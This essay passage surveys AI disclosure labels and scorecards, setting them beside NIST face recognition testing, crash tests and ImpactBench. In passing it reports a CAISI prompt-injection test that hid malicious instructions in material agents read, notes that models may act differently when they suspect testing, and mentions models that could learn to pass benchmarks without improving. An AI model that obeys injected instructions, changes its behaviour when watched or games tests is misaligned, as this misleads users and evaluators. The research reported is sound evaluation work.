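Shen and colleagues want lawmakers to set a clear goal for each disclosure and require a common format on a single website. They want one agency to be responsible for enforcement, with enough funding and with penalties that match the harm. They also want disclosures to be written for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. These remedies are sensible, and the European Commission has already issued a standard template. They would help enforcement most and consumer choice least, because a clearer summary doesn't give buyers an alternative.

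Checking whether a summary is true is harder, because outsiders can't reliably work out a model's training data from the finished model. Even searching the data for a passage isn't enough, because a model can reproduce a text from overlapping fragments without having trained on an exact match. Shen and colleagues suggest research on several methods. For example, writers could plant unique phrases in their work and later test whether a model had learned them, and developers could commit to a dataset before training and then prove mathematically that they used nothing else. Until such methods work at scale, regulators will need access to the data or will have to rely on complaints from people who know a disclosure is false.

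### Do readers understand the labels?

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people about labels for two image-recognition models. The labels imitated the European Union's colored energy labels, with grades for accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness. One participant compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. Many said the labels would help them choose a model or explain one to a customer. Seeing energy use on the label also made them talk about it more, so whoever chooses what a label lists has some influence over what buyers care about.

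Many participants misread the labels, however. One thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely made things up, when it meant that the model could cope with images altered to fool it. Another asked what a green grade meant for him. Several could not tell how the separate grades produced the overall one. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the labels were too technical for laypeople and not detailed enough for experts, and suggested interactive labels that readers could adjust to their needs. Interactive labels would help experts, but products would be harder to compare if everyone saw a different label.

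The conclusion about laypeople is partly a guess, because the study included none. All 16 participants knew something about AI, and 11 had built or trained models. If they misread the labels, the public would probably do worse. The researchers also asked participants for their opinions of the labels but didn't test whether the labels helped them choose better models. Many participants wanted an official or independent body to issue the labels, but they struggled to name one, and nearly half worried that such a body might be biased or that companies might game its ratings.

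*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on how labels affect behavior. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Earlier experiments had found that such flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

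The plain AI banner, the kind some legislators want chatbots to carry, had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

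The contrast is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to about 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect that would matter, so the warnings may have helped slightly. The evidence on making amends is more discouraging, at least for the longer warning, where the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

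Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. They recommend changing the chatbot itself, for instance by having it ask questions before it takes sides. Warnings might still encourage companies to do this, because people who saw them were less inclined to come back. But everyone in the experiment used the same chatbot, so the results could not show whether people would have switched to a less flattering one.

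## Can a laboratory score AI as NIST scores face recognition?

People can switch to a better product only if someone has compared the products. NIST has compared face recognition software since 2000, and Blumenthal cited its results in 2023 as a model for AI.

### How NIST tests face recognition

Any organization in the world can enter the Face Recognition Vendor Test for free at any time, according to *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, Romine's 2020 testimony to Congress as head of the NIST laboratory that runs the test. A developer sends NIST a program, and NIST runs it on photographs the developer has not seen, many of them from government records such as mugshots. The program is not allowed to learn from the photographs during the test. NIST then publishes the error rates on its website under the developer's name.

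The software can make two kinds of error. In a *false match*, it treats photos of two different people as the same person, and in a *false non-match*, it fails to match two photos of one person. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who administers the test, says that no single percentage can express a program's accuracy. The program gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and someone has to set the threshold at which a score counts as a match. Lowering the threshold reduces false non-matches but increases false matches. NIST therefore sets every program's threshold to give the same false match rate, and ranks the programs by how many true matches they miss.

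Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports, for example, that in March 2026 a program from the company Iris ID had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001. This means it would miss about 108 matches in 10,000 comparisons of two photos of the same person, and wrongly match about one pair in a million comparisons of different people. It ranked only 112th in its category.

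One false match in a million is a low rate for unlocking a phone. But if a program compared a suspect's photo with ten million others at that rate, it would produce about ten false matches.

NIST's best-known study, from December 2019, tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people to see how results differed between groups of people. When the programs compared one photo with another, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. False matches were more common for women than for men, for old and young people than for middle-aged people, and for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Some programs from Asian developers had no gap between Asian and white faces. The training photos may explain this, but NIST did not investigate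 the cause.

In searches of a whole database, most programs made more false matches for African American women. But some of the most accurate programs had similar false match rates for all the groups NIST compared. A buyer worried about bias could therefore use the results to choose a better program, which a general warning about face recognition would not allow.

Developers care about the results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced its top performance in the database test in an August press release. It is harder to tell how much the test has improved the software. Romine reported "massive gains in accuracy" between 2013 and 2018, but attributed them to a new technique, deep neural networks, which developers had good reason to adopt even without the test. Buyers could at least see from the results which companies had used the technique best.

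In 2023 NIST split the program in two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers matching, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other tasks, such as estimating a person's age. Both depend on the government's willingness to continue them. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Arvind Raman, the nominee for NIST director, to promise to continue the testing and keep the results public. Raman would not commit to either, as Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight* reports.

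The usual objection to NIST's scores is that they don't show how a system will perform when police use it. NIST tests the software, but an investigation also depends on the quality of the photo, who is in the database and what officers do with the result. Police searches often return a list of the most similar faces, so somebody comes first even if the culprit is not in the database. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, for stealing watches after a search with a blurry surveillance image turned up his old driver's license photo. A better program might have left him off the list, but a laboratory error rate doesn't measure whether police look for other evidence before they arrest someone.

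Tests in more realistic conditions can fill part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, in which some systems detected the faces of 99.7 percent of lighter-skinned people but only about 76 percent of darker-skinned people. Those systems used older, nonproprietary methods, so the results are weak evidence about the best commercial products. They still show that a system can fail at detecting faces, before it compares any.

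### Crash-test stars and Underwriters Laboratories

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing crash-test results for new cars in the late 1970s and converted them to a scale of one to five stars in the 1990s. It gets the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't send it specially strengthened ones. In its frontal test, a car with dummies inside hits a rigid barrier at 35 miles an hour. Manufacturers must print the stars on the window sticker.

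By the mid-2000s most new cars earned four or five stars, so buyers had little to compare. NHTSA made the tests harder for 2011 models, much as the EPA raises the threshold for Energy Star, but high scores soon became common again. The high scores are partly a success, because cars got safer in the kinds of crash that NHTSA tests.

A car that does well in one crash test may do worse in a different crash. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Some manufacturers responded by strengthening that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for protecting the driver. Only one would have earned the top rating for protecting the passenger.

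Underwriters Laboratories, which issues the UL mark, began in 1894, when insurers wanted to know which electrical equipment would start fires. Manufacturers pay it to test products against written safety standards, and inspectors later visit the factories to check that the products have not changed. The fee gives the laboratory a reason to please manufacturers, who can take their business to a rival. But insurers and building inspectors would soon stop trusting the mark if appliances carrying it kept catching fire. A private laboratory that tested chatbots would face less pressure to be strict, because harm from bad advice is harder to trace to a chatbot than a fire is to an appliance.

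### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test

NIST's face recognition test works well because it has one task, a known right answer, test data that developers can't see and a product that stays fixed during the test. Crash tests meet all of these conditions except the hidden data, since manufacturers know exactly how the car will hit the barrier. The seven SUVs show what can happen as a result. All four conditions are hard to meet with a general-purpose AI model.

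People use the same chatbot to write software, plan meals and talk about a divorce, and a good score on one of these is weak evidence of how well it does the others. A laboratory can test the chatbot on many tasks, but then it has to decide how much each should count.

NIST knows who is in its photographs, so it can check a face recognition system's matches. Some tasks for a language model also have answers that a tester can check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. But whether someone should leave a job has no such answer, so the tester has to rely on a rating from a person or another model.

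Keeping the test data hidden is difficult because of the benchmark contamination that Marcus described. Many tests are on the public internet, along with discussions of the answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote roughly 1,000 new school math problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both, so contamination doesn't invalidate every high score.

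New test questions help only until the developer can train on them. NIST runs face recognition programs on its own computers, but a tester usually has to send questions to a chatbot through the developer's servers. The developer could then keep the questions and train on them, unless a contract forbids it.

Developers also replace their models every few months and may change the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model even more often, so a score can be out of date before a buyer sees it. Face recognition has a milder form of this problem. Romine noted that some of the programs NIST tests are prototypes that nobody can buy yet. In slides that chart one company's error rates from 2017 to 2026, Grother warns that buyers may still be running an old version.

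Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

A laboratory can still test a model on something narrow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's center for AI testing, publishes evaluations of individual models and guidance on how to run them. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent read while working for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. The test had one task and a clear wrong answer, like NIST's face recognition test.

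But CAISI chooses which models to write about, rather than running a permanent ranking that any developer can enter. Part of its job is to assess foreign competitors. It also tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements, but has published much less about those.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids most of these difficulties by scoring what companies disclose instead of how their models behave. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities check whether each company has disclosed 100 items, such as the computing power it used for training or its policy on whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Two researchers judged every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time.

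The index measures disclosure rather than safety. A company gets credit for publishing the results of its risk tests even if they are alarming. For some items, a company can earn the point by explaining that it doesn't have a figure and naming the supplier that does.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which all scored 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

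Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74 percent the year before.

The 2024 edition is good evidence that a scorecard can get AI companies to disclose more. Participating companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items. But the effort seems to have limits. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. Refrigerator makers treated the Energy Star threshold similarly. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

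### The AI Energy Score

Hugging Face and several partners launched the AI Energy Score in February 2025. Its name and star come from Energy Star, but it uses a graded scale, like the EnergyGuide label, and awards one to five stars. The test runs each model on the same type of Nvidia chip, gives it 1,000 inputs for a task, such as generating text or recognizing speech, and measures how much electricity the chip uses. The project sorts the models for each task into five bands, with five stars for those that use the least energy.

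This energy rating is closer to NIST's face recognition test than most AI scorecards are, because electricity is easy to measure and a model that anyone can download does not change after it is tested. But the stars cover only energy use, so a buyer needs a second score for the quality of the model's answers. Outsiders also can't run the test on a closed model, so its developer would have to run it.

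*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) tested whether people would act on this kind of information. The study asked 365 British workers to choose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. When people saw only those stars, 4.7 percent chose the weaker model. When they also saw energy grades, an F for the stronger model and a B for the weaker one, 39.3 percent chose the weaker one.

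That is a large effect, but the study took about ten minutes, and nobody's work depended on the answers. People would probably give up less quality for a task that mattered to them.

The two models were secretly the same, but people who chose the "efficient" one were less satisfied with it (a median rating of 5.33, compared with 6) and thought its answers were slightly worse. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. They may be right, but people chose their own model, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. If it is a placebo effect, the three stars for performance are a more likely cause than the good energy grade, which would mean a low score can make a product seem worse than it is.

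### MIT's AI Nutrition Label

MIT's AI Nutrition Label, released in October 2026, tries to grade how chatbots treat their users, which is much harder than scoring face recognition. Despite its name, it is a scorecard, because outside researchers produce the grades.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten chatbots for 809 behaviors, 460 desirable and 349 harmful, drawn from existing tests and expert proposals. For each behavior, an AI model wrote three situations, each with an adult and a teenage version. A second model played the user for up to six turns, often pressing the chatbot to misbehave. A third model read the conversation and judged whether the behavior had occurred. Across the ten chatbots, this came to 48,540 conversations.

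The chatbots showed the desirable behavior in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behavior only 16.3 percent of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. It first asked for the student's own ideas but wrote the whole essay under pressure.

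The label presents these results as letter grades. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got a B- overall, with an A- for avoiding made-up facts and an F for promoting learning. Claude Sonnet 5 got a C+ overall, with an A- and a D- in those two categories.

The overall grades make the two chatbots look further apart than they are, since the underlying scores were 0.71 and 0.69. The order also depends on which of two valid methods the researchers use to combine the results. Luna is better at avoiding harm, by 66.3 percent to 63.6 percent, if every conversation counts equally, but Claude Sonnet 5 is ahead by 59.3 percent to 58.5 percent if each of the tests that supplied the behaviors counts equally.

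There also isn't always a right answer to grade against. In one conversation, a simulated user who was weighing a job offer got frustrated with balanced advice and demanded a decision. GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers count this as a failure because the chatbot took over the user's choice, but some people would call it a straight answer to a direct question. Experts disagree about such cases too. On four behaviors that several experts graded, pairs of them gave the same verdict 44 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the behavior. The automated judge agreed with the majority in a respectable 83 percent of cases, but a majority verdict means less when experts are so divided.

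The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten chatbots it graded. Claude Sonnet 5, which played the user, was also one of the ten. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the situations and drafted the list of behaviors. The four chatbots with the best scores for desirable behavior all came from those two companies. This doesn't prove bias, because both companies make strong models. Another company's model could grade the same conversations as an easy check. The project also had support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org, but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash came only sixth for desirable behavior.

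MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that its scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. The scores also don't show that anyone learned less or became more dependent on a chatbot. Because the researchers tested the underlying models, a company's finished app, with its own instructions and safeguards, might do better or worse.

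The platform publishes the situations and the full conversations, so a reader who doubts an F can look up what the chatbot did to get it. NIST can't do this without revealing its test photographs. But developers can also read what the platform publishes, and a future model could learn to pass these 4,854 situations without treating its users any better.
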